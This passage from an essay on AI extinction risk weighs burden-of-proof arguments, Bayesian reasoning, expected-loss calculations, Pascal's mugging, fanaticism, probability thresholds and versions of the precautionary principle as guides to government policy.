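The premise alone doesn't settle who has to prove what, because people exposed to a risk can also reasonably object. A town would not accept an explosives factory on its high street just because the owner rejected the neighbours' estimate of the danger. Allowing the factory would also be an imposition, since it would expose people to a risk they never agreed to. Drug laws restrict companies before anyone has been hurt, and require them to show that a product is safe. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that chemists can demonstrate the danger of explosives, and that drug companies and regulators agree on what a clinical trial proves. But this answer relies on the quality of the evidence rather than on the premise.

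By May 2026 the two critics were describing a sliding scale, on which more extraordinary measures need stronger justification. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call a measure more extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. Each of these features raises the justification required. They don't rule out precaution. Voluntary testing before a model's release is low on their scale, and they consider export controls on chips a modest measure. Licences for every new model and a ban on downloadable ones would be near the top.

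They also give a historical reason for caution. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some, because it feared that criminals would use it to hide from the police. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

### Extraordinary claims

Many sceptics rely on a maxim popularised by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Extinction by AI is an extraordinary claim by most people's standards. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote a scenario in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. The psychologist Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, points out that this makes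 extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican presidential nomination in 2028.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives the maxim an exact form. The odds on a claim after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at a probability of one in a million needs a Bayes factor of about 110,000 to reach 10%, while someone who starts at 1% needs a factor of only 11.

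Extraordinary evidence in this sense can look ordinary. A particular ticket in a lottery with ten million tickets has a one in ten million chance of winning, yet most people would believe a newspaper that printed its number as the winner. If the paper prints the right number 99% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, it is about a billion times more likely to print that ticket's number if the ticket won than if it didn't. A plausible argument that AI will kill everyone is much weaker evidence, because clever people also produce plausible arguments for false conclusions.

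The maxim doesn't provide a starting probability. The sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project started from different ones, so a claim that is extraordinary to the sceptics is much less so to the concerned group. The maxim also sets a standard for belief, and action may require less. In the earlier example of a government choosing whether to restrain a technology, the break-even probability was 0.4%. A minister who starts at 1% is already above that, while one who starts at one in a million would need evidence that raises the probability about 4,000-fold. That is a great deal of evidence, but far less than it would take to reach 10%.

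### Ignorance is no evidence of safety

The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that their argument also applies to their own conclusions. In the 2024 essay they also call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (the risk of extinction). Readers of AI as Normal Technology asked how anyone could know this if the probabilities are unknowable. There is no reference class for the effect of AI restrictions on extinction either.

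The earlier example assumed that restraint halves the probability of catastrophe. If restraint were equally likely to raise that probability by half, the two effects would cancel out and restraint would never be worth its cost. The Knight Institute essay argues that restrictions would leave society dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw could affect everyone, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restrictions would also keep outside researchers from studying the most advanced systems. These are good reasons to expect some harm, but they don't show that the harm would exceed the benefit of slowing a dangerous technology.

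Another reader borrowed an example usually credited to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose humanity received a reliable but vague message that aliens would arrive in twenty years. No reference class or theory would give the probability of disaster, yet hardly anyone would conclude that governments should carry on as usual. The mathematician Gowers responded similarly to AI. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be and thought the stakes were high enough that many people should be trying to find out.

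The comparison is slightly unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't recommend doing nothing and want far more research on risks. It also assumes that the aliens are certain to come, whereas the critics doubt that an uncontrollable AI will ever exist. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues goals its developers never intended, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. Astronomers could wait for those measurements without bringing the asteroid any closer, but AI companies continue to build more powerful systems while researchers study whether they are safe.

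### The number a government acts on anyway

Many forecasters add that a government can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. In the earlier example, a government that proceeds is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 0.4%, even if it has never discussed that figure. Critics could challenge the estimate more easily if it were published.

This reply is sound as far as it goes, but an observer can learn less from it than it seems. The break-even point rises with the losses restraint would cause, so nobody can work out what a government believes without knowing how large it thinks those losses would be. The government might also be following a rule about coercion that has nothing to do with minimising expected loss. Narayanan and Kapoor could say this of themselves, but they would still have to admit that their rule has a downside, which is greater if the danger is real.

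One reader of the essay argued that forecasts of AI risk lack a baseline, which is a problem for both sides. For an asteroid, the baseline is what happens if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them, so nobody can say what "no safety work" would mean. Forecasters can avoid this problem by comparing two specified policies, as the Queensland survey did.

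### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence alone can't settle whether a scientist should accept a hypothesis. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so the scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, accepting that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient requires stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of faults, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone.

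Suppose throwing away a good batch means a loss of 10 units in either factory, while selling a faulty batch of buckles means a loss of 40 and selling a poisonous batch of the drug means a loss of 10,000. To minimise expected loss, the buckle maker should sell whenever the chance that the batch is good exceeds 80%, and the drug maker whenever it exceeds about 99.9%. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic test wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

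Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas shows in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that it affects research long before anyone draws a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical's toxicologists of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, which regulators relied on for years. Pathologists have examined the study's rat liver slides three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven pathologists convened at the paper industry's request disagreed so often that they settled the classification by majority vote. Calling every doubtful slide harmless will miss some cancers and encourage rules that are too lax, while calling every doubtful slide cancerous will encourage rules that are too strict, and examining the slides can't settle which mistake is worse.

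Narayanan and Kapoor face the same choice. They require a well-founded probability before the state restricts anyone, which reduces false alarms but accepts more missed warnings. That may be the right balance when the danger is mild and the restriction is burdensome. It is harder to defend when the missed warning could be about human extinction. But inductive risk doesn't justify acting on every frightening story either. Douglas considers it implausible to care about only one kind of error, and overregulation is a real harm in her example.

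An old objection is that scientists should only report probabilities and let others decide whether they are high enough. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. He was right that this takes judgement, but a forecaster who reports 3% leaves the minister more of the decision than one who calls the danger "serious" or "negligible", because those words combine an estimate with an opinion about what is tolerable.

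One of the main reasons forecasters give for using numbers is that words are ambiguous. A reader of AI as Normal Technology observed that "extremely unlikely" can mean 2% to one person and one in a million to another, and the two call for very different policies. Numbers also make it easier to see when opinion is changing. Forecasters on the website Metaculus collectively put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still ruling one out. The invasion began thirteen days later. People could check that forecast within weeks, but they can check a p(doom) for 2100 early only if its author also says what should happen sooner.

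### What would count as justification

Harford asks what forecasts of doom are meant to achieve. People make predictions as small talk, to attract attention and to build a reputation. Some predictions do help people make decisions, but even an accurate one may not. He describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what kinds of machine would supply it. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops and games consoles. A p(doom) has a similar weakness, because a government can't use it to work out which danger to guard against.

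The critics now propose measures that don't require an estimate of p(doom). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. They favour a broad set of defences and regard resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test regularly whether AI can carry out long, open-ended projects, so that society gets early warning.

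Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on employment or military spending. Forecasters can build a track record on these questions if they define them well. In 2024 Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it had little bearing on policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

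For extinction itself, they ask forecasters to explain their method and evidence, and leave policymakers to judge whether the explanation is good enough. They praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only researchers' average answers. A useful explanation must also specify the danger. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula that defines risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and the vulnerability of what is exposed. He complains that people who warn of extinction name the hazard only as "AI", which he considers too vague to analyse. A forecaster could answer him by naming a particular kind of system, how it might escape control and which defences would have to fail, and then estimating the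 probability of each step separately.

Evidence from smaller disasters could support some of those estimates, as small impacts do for asteroids. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Researchers will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses against events, but extrapolating from a thousand deaths to a billion would still require a theory of how AI accidents grow, which is what superforecasters and AI experts disagree about most. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that extinction forecasts could in principle become reliable enough for policy, but they don't expect this soon.

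## Multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss

Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to justify a probability before a government acts on it. People who calculate expected loss can often work with a rough estimate, because a large enough loss can make action worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a disaster would cost $600 trillion, and a $10 billion programme would reduce the risk by a tenth. The programme pays for itself if the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 6,000, so a government deciding whether to fund it doesn't need to know whether the chance is 0.1% or 10%.

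### The case for multiplying

The $600 trillion is Richard Posner's estimate of the cost of human extinction. Posner, then a US federal judge, was a leading figure in the economic analysis of law. His 2004 book *Catastrophe* covers asteroid impacts, a runaway chain reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. As Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a review of the book, Posner thought that all four deserved more attention than they were getting and that cost-benefit analysis could help assess them. Posner (2008) notes that the asteroid that exploded above Siberia in 1908 was only about 200 feet across but might have killed millions of people if it had exploded over a major city.

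A hostile review in Mises Daily argues that the $600 trillion figure inadvertently proves the whole method absurd, because some things have no price. But a government that refuses to put a price on extinction still has to decide how much to spend on telescopes. The figure is also low by official standards. It comes to about $75,000 per person alive today, whereas US agencies commonly value a life at more than $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

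Philosophers who make the same argument usually also count the people who would never be born. Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, thinks that most of what humanity stands to lose lies in the future. In 2013, Nick Bostrom calculated how large that loss could be. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

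Gowers estimates that a 0.1% cut in extinction risk would save eight million lives, which is 0.1% of the people now alive and leaves out future generations. He was explaining why he supports Jacob Tsimerman, who announced after winning a Fields Medal in 2026 that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. The estimate assumes that the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. If mathematicians like Tsimerman instead removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, lowering it to 9.99%, they would save about 800,000 lives in expectation.

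In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues, with almost no arithmetic, that AI risk warrants urgent research and precautions. He thinks that humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of this happening within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. He leaves open which precautions to take.

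If superintelligence has a 1% chance of being developed, and would then have a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction is 0.1%. That is below the 0.4% at which restraint became worthwhile in the earlier example, but it could easily justify research, which costs much less. One reader replied to Chappell that companies, universities and governments already take AI risk seriously, and that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Both points are reasons to expect less from extra effort. A programme that removes none of the danger is worthless however large the loss, so the calculation should also include how much the programme would reduce the risk.

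### Counting only people alive today

Suppose a $100 billion programme would lower the chance of extinction in the next few years by 0.1 percentage points. Its value for money depends on whose lives count.

| Whose lives count | Number of lives | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans alive today | 340 million | 340,000 | $290,000 |
| Everyone alive today | 8.2 billion | 8.2 million | $12,000 |
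| Future generations, on Bostrom's estimate | 10¹⁶ | 10 trillion | 1 cent |

A US agency that counted only benefits to Americans would consider this programme a bargain, because such agencies routinely accept rules that cost many times more per life saved. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues on these grounds that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending on catastrophic risk. It also argues that a policy based on this analysis would be acceptable in a democracy and would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one designed around the distant future.

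A charitable donor might choose differently, because malaria bed nets save a life for about $5,000. A donor who counts only people now alive would do better to buy nets. If she also counts Bostrom's future generations, the programme to reduce extinction risk is about 500,000 times as cost-effective as the nets. Counting future generations therefore affects a donor's choice between causes much more than a government's decision about whether a safety measure is worth its price.

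Gowers's figure of eight million also depends on the disaster happening soon. Most of today's adults will be dead by 2100, so counting only people alive now would leave out most of the victims of an extinction in that year.

### How many future lives are at stake

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives matter as much as present ones. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that calculations like Bostrom's greatly overestimate the number of future lives.

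For Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people to live, humanity would have to survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires the average risk of extinction to stay below about two in a million per century. Ord's estimate for the next hundred years is nearly 100,000 times higher. A reduction in extinction risk that looks tiny over the full billion years therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, and people alive today have little control over the risks their distant descendants will face.

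If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries. Bostrom's estimate of the future population then shrinks from 10¹⁶ to about four billion. At 1% per century it would be about 100 billion. Writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Thorstad concludes that someone who thinks existential risk is 100 times greater than he does should be 100 times less enthusiastic about reducing it, because averting one disaster achieves less if another is likely to follow. This doesn't apply if humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

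Thorstad applies these corrections to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the benefits of spending $250 billion to prevent biological disasters. They assumed the money would lower the risk from such disasters by 1%. One of their three models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If we also assume that the money lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. That is hundreds of times worse value than the best global health charities. But rich countries often pay tens of thousands of dollars for an extra year of healthy life, so a government might still consider the money well spent.

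Bostrom also assumes a stable population. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and in one projection that Thorstad cites, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills everyone. If we count 30 billion future people as well as everyone now alive, the $100 billion programme in the table would cost about $2,600 per life, which is less than bed nets cost but far more than a cent. Thorstad accepts that such long projections may be wrong. Digital minds, if people ever create them, could also multiply much faster than humans.

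These objections weaken the claim that preventing extinction is vastly more important than everything else, but they don't affect Gowers's figure, which counts only people already alive. Defenders of the claim reply that the risk might fall and stay low. On Bostrom's figures, even a 1% chance that humanity lasts for the full ten million centuries is worth 10¹⁴ lives in expectation. A 1% chance is not negligible, but the same argument works with much smaller chances and much larger futures.

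### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom has made the argument with far more extreme numbers. He estimated that a technologically mature civilisation could support at least 10⁵² lives, most of them digital, and gave that estimate a 1% chance of being correct. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ lives. *Help me understand this expected value calculation* describes a reader's failed attempt to reproduce this result. Multiplying Bostrom's numbers gives 10³⁰, ten billion times his answer. The stakes are so large that an error of this size doesn't change the conclusion, which is a reason to be suspicious of the method.

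Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs anything they give up for it. In 2007, Yudkowsky described a similar problem with finite numbers in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets it. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes. The mugger's number has four arrows and is far larger still.

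A sensible person gives the threat a minuscule probability, but it is hard to make that probability as small as the number is large. A common method for assigning probabilities to untested hypotheses favours those with short descriptions, and 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to describe. Adding another arrow makes the threat unimaginably worse but hardly more complicated, so its probability hardly falls. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone should pay, and wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay. He was worried about an AI that multiplied probabilities by stakes and had no common sense to stop it from paying.

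Bostrom (2009) tells the story as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. Pascal has ten livres in his wallet, which he values as much as one happy day. He puts the chance that a mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Multiplying the two gives 100 expected days in return for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

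Pascal could object that larger promises deserve more doubt. Earlier in the dialogue, he puts the chance that the mugger would bring him 100 livres the next day at one in a thousand, and the chance of 20,000 much lower. If the probability always falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. This rule describes ordinary swindlers well, and a sceptic could generalise it by shrinking all extravagant estimates towards a modest prior expectation. But Pascal would have to apply it without limit, and he has no evidence from experience that a promise of 10⁴⁰ days is ten times less credible than a promise of 10³⁹.

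He could also object that paying is as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one, but this objection works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. With stakes this large, even a tiny difference between them outweighs everything else.

The problem can arise without any appeal to magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a quiet pub asks for a pint of beer, arguing that everyday actions have a very small but real chance of affecting humanity's future. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake and buying the pint has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of preventing extinction, buying it saves ten lives in expectation.

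### A chain of reasonable trades

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a large enough prize or loss, however small, outweighs any certain outcome. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* why this view is difficult to reject, even for someone who dislikes the muggings. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one with a 99.9% chance of ten years. She accepts, and he offers further exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

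| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 5,000 | 1 followed by 5,000 zeros | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them she has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has one of three unattractive features. A "reckless" theory implies that she should make every trade, a position other philosophers call fanaticism. A "timid" theory implies that she should refuse some trade, even though it offers a vastly larger payoff for a tiny drop in probability. A "non-transitive" theory implies that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first. A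 dealer could exploit someone with such preferences by charging her for a series of trades that ends with her original ticket, leaving her with less money.

The simplest defence of timidity is that the value of extra life has an upper limit, so beyond some point more years add almost nothing. This view has some appeal for one person's lifespan. It is less plausible for suffering, because another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when it follows many others.

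The same chain works for disasters. An accident that is certain to kill 1,000 people seems less bad than a 99.9% chance of one that kills 10,000, which seems less bad than a 99.8% chance of one that kills 100,000. After enough steps, a government would have to accept the certain deaths of 1,000 people to avoid a nearly impossible disaster. But someone who counts only people now alive runs out of potential victims before the seventh step, when the probability is still above 99%. For that person, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, so the pub mugger can threaten only a small expected loss.

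Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts the reckless conclusion. His main example is a choice between spending $2,000 to save one person from malaria and spending it on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson's intuition is to save the person, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million.

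Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism has stranger consequences than accepting it. If the total value of all lives has an upper limit, the value of adding more lives depends on how close the total already is to that limit, and therefore on how many people lived well in the past. A donor might have to learn how many people lived well in ancient Egypt before choosing between malaria nets and research. In another of his cases, someone knows she would rank one gamble above another whatever she learned about ancient India, but doesn't rank them that way before learning it.

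Reckless theories have problems too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory values even the smallest chance of an infinite reward above any finite good, however certain. Someone who followed it might have to neglect everything else in life to improve her chance of reaching heaven very slightly. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) defends a middle position, on which reasonable people may differ in how much weight they give to extreme risks, but the most sweeping forms of both fanaticism and its opposite are irrational.

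### Ignoring very small probabilities

The most direct way to avoid the muggings is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 because that was about the chance of a healthy 56-year-old man dying within a day, a risk such men ignore. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently revived the idea, and Monton suggests a personal threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which, like Buffon's, is high enough for Pascal to refuse the mugger.

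These cut-offs differ by a factor of 200 billion, and Buffon's would exclude many risks that governments now manage. Any threshold also makes policy depend on almost undetectable differences in probability. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, a government would give full weight to a 1 in 9,999 chance of extinction and none to a 1 in 10,001 chance. If astronomers slightly lowered their estimate of an asteroid's risk, the government could go from treating it as a national emergency to ignoring it.

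The rule also depends on how finely people divide outcomes. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 1%. Splitting it equally among a hundred years and five possible causes gives 500 outcomes, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000. All of them fall below Buffon's cut-off, so a government that considered them separately would ignore a 1% chance of extinction. A defender of the rule can solve this by grouping outcomes by how bad they are and applying the cut-off to the whole group. But the group then needs a boundary, and moving it slightly could again change the government's policy.

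Small risks also add up. The chance of dying on one short car journey is roughly one in several million, but an American's lifetime chance of dying on the road is about 1 in 100. Someone who ignored the risk on each journey would never wear a seat belt. Similarly, if 1,000 laboratories each run a 1 in 100,000 risk of releasing a deadly virus, the chance of at least one release is about 1%, even though each laboratory could truthfully call its own risk negligible. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugger without removing the case for concern about the distant future. One reason is that many people can together prevent a disaster that each of them has almost no chance of preventing alone.

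### When the expected loss has no limit

In 2009, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate policy faces a related problem. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10 units, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If the probabilities were instead 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and so on, falling a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in the loss, the possibilities would add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the total would be only about 0.11.

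A distribution has a thick tail when the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman thought that the possible warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide has a thick tail, because scientists have to estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data and can't rule out that the true spread is much wider than it appears. He combined this with a standard economic assumption that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Under these conditions the expected loss is infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost everything today to reduce the danger, a result known as the dismal theorem. Weitzman accepted that any real analysis would have to cap the worst loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the size of the cap.

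William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied that the theorem relies on an extreme aversion to risk. The science writer Ronald Bailey describes the reply in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk of total destruction?*. Nordhaus calculated that, by the same reasoning, the world would pay $10 trillion to avoid a one in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike, when it was actually spending perhaps $4 million a year. With Posner's figure of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction, avoiding that risk would be worth only $6,000.

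Actual spending doesn't prove much, since Posner's complaint was that governments spend too little on such dangers. The $10 trillion figure is a stronger objection, because few people who thought about it would agree to pay that much. The theorem gives an infinite answer because it puts no limit on the loss, so it fails for anyone who thinks that even the end of civilisation would be a finite loss. But Weitzman's point about thick tails still holds when the loss is limited. If the probability of extreme warming falls slowly as warming increases, most of the expected loss can come from outcomes far worse than the central forecast. An analyst who calculates the damage from only the most likely warming could then greatly underestimate the value of cutting emissions.

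### A 10% forecast and a one-in-20-billion chance

Forecasters give extinction from AI a far higher probability than Pascal gave the mugger, so it is unfair to dismiss concern about AI as a case of Pascal's mugging, as critics sometimes do. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave extinction by 2100 a median probability of 3%, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% was almost 40 times Buffon's cut-off. People routinely insure their homes against less likely losses. The forecasts may be wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that nobody can justify them, but neither objection concerns fanaticism.

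One person's chance of making the difference can be much smaller. A donor who gives $5,000 to the $100 billion programme pays for one 20-millionth of its budget. If the programme lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and every dollar contributes equally, her donation has about a one in 20 billion chance of preventing extinction. Counting only people now alive, her donation saves 0.4 of a life in expectation, whereas the same money spent on bed nets would save about one. If she counts Bostrom's future generations, it saves 500,000. Her reason for preferring the programme to bed nets therefore depends on giving weight to an extremely small probability, even though the danger may be quite likely.

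A government, by contrast, can fund the whole programme and lower the risk by 1 part in 1,000, which is well within the range that safety regulators deal with. If every donor and taxpayer refused to contribute because no single contribution was likely to matter, nobody would fund a programme that was worthwhile for all of them. Voters in a large election face the same problem, and many vote anyway.

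Tarsney also points out that such a donor makes a small change to a probability that was already substantial, for example by lowering a 10% risk very slightly, rather than creating a tiny chance of survival where none existed. A rule that ignores unlikely outcomes doesn't require her to ignore this change, because neither extinction nor survival is unlikely. To reject the donation, she would need a further rule against giving weight to small changes in large probabilities, and people who followed that rule would also ignore their individual share of any large public effort.

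Yudkowsky thinks people worried about extinction shouldn't argue from tiny probabilities of vast losses. He believes that some ways of reducing the risk have a reasonable chance of working and should be funded first. He also objects that someone who would recommend the same policy however small the probability has stopped responding to evidence. If a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of extinction justified halting AI development, there would be no reason to find out whether the true figure was 10% or 0.1%.

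## Precautionary rules and what makes a threat plausible enough

Calculating an expected loss requires at least a rough probability. The precautionary principle is meant for threats that are too serious to ignore but too poorly understood for anyone to give a reliable probability. Its supporters often cite asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that people disregarded the danger to the lungs because scientists had not proved it, and by the time scientists had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

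### Harm, evidence and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the precautionary principle specifies a level of harm, a level of evidence that an activity might cause it, and a remedy. One rule might require a government to suspend sales of a pesticide if it could wipe out a region's bees and laboratory tests show that it disorients them. A stricter rule might require a ban as soon as one beekeeper reports losses. Both are precautionary principles, so supporting the precautionary principle doesn't commit someone to a particular policy until they specify all three parts.

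The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars them from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists produced a stronger version at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. They called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the causes are not fully established, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

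If governments applied these rules to AI, the Rio version would stop a minister from rejecting safety tests merely because nobody has proved that AI is dangerous. She could still reject them as too expensive for the protection they give. Under the Wingspread version, a company would have to show, to some agreed standard, that its model was safe before releasing it.

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the weak versions sensible, but he later complained that they are trivial because everyone already accepts that regulators can act without absolute proof. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees, arguing that governments that took the weak version seriously could not rely on methods that need exact probabilities when nobody has any. In many historical cases, opponents of regulation have also used the lack of final proof to argue for delay. Narayanan and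 Kapoor's demand for a well-founded probability before a government imposes burdensome restrictions comes close to what the Rio version forbids, although they accept less burdensome measures without one.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) mainly criticizes the strong version of the principle. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all" because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, halting AI development might delay a treatment for the next pandemic or leave the most powerful systems to a less careful country. If any possible risk is enough to forbid an action, the strong principle forbids both building advanced AI and banning it.

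The economist Alan Randall, who has written a book on precaution, replies that this objection assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to serious threats, and in past cases the two were often far from equal. But he accepts that a precaution shouldn't increase the overall danger.

Steel builds this requirement into his version through a rule of proportionality, which has two parts. The first is consistency, meaning that a principle must not condemn the precaution it recommends. Suppose a rule forbids anything that could conceivably lead to human extinction. It would forbid advanced AI, but it would also forbid a ban on AI, because nuclear powers could go to war over enforcing the ban. Steel would raise the standard of evidence just enough that the rule no longer condemned its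 own remedy. A rule that required a detailed and credible account of how the disaster would happen might cover AI but not the war, or it might cover both. That depends on the evidence, and people who disagree about AI will also disagree about this.

The second part is efficiency, which means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass the first test. If testing models before release would provide the required level of safety, a government should choose testing over a ban. Randall adds that a good remedy produces information about the threat. The more information a remedy is likely to produce, the weaker the evidence needed to begin it. This favours tests and monitoring over measures that only stop an activity.

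### Maximin

Many philosophers have tried to state precaution as an exact rule using maximin, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This requires ranking the outcomes but not knowing their probabilities. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to restrain a dangerous technology, restraint meant a loss of 2 units and a catastrophe a loss of 1,000. The three possible states were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that restraint would prevent, and a catastrophe that would happen either way.

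| States considered | Worst outcome of proceeding | Worst outcome of restraint | Maximin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | −1,000 | −1,002 | Proceed |
| Without "catastrophe either way" | −1,000 | −2 | Restrain |

With all three states, maximin favours proceeding, because a government that restrains the technology might bear the losses from restraint and suffer the catastrophe as well. This is true for any value of p, the probability of catastrophe if the government proceeds. If p were 99%, proceeding would have an expected loss of 990 units and restraint one of 497, but maximin would still favour proceeding.

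Without the third state, restraint always works, and maximin favours it however small p is. If p were one in a billion, the government would give up 2 units to avoid an expected loss of a millionth of a unit.

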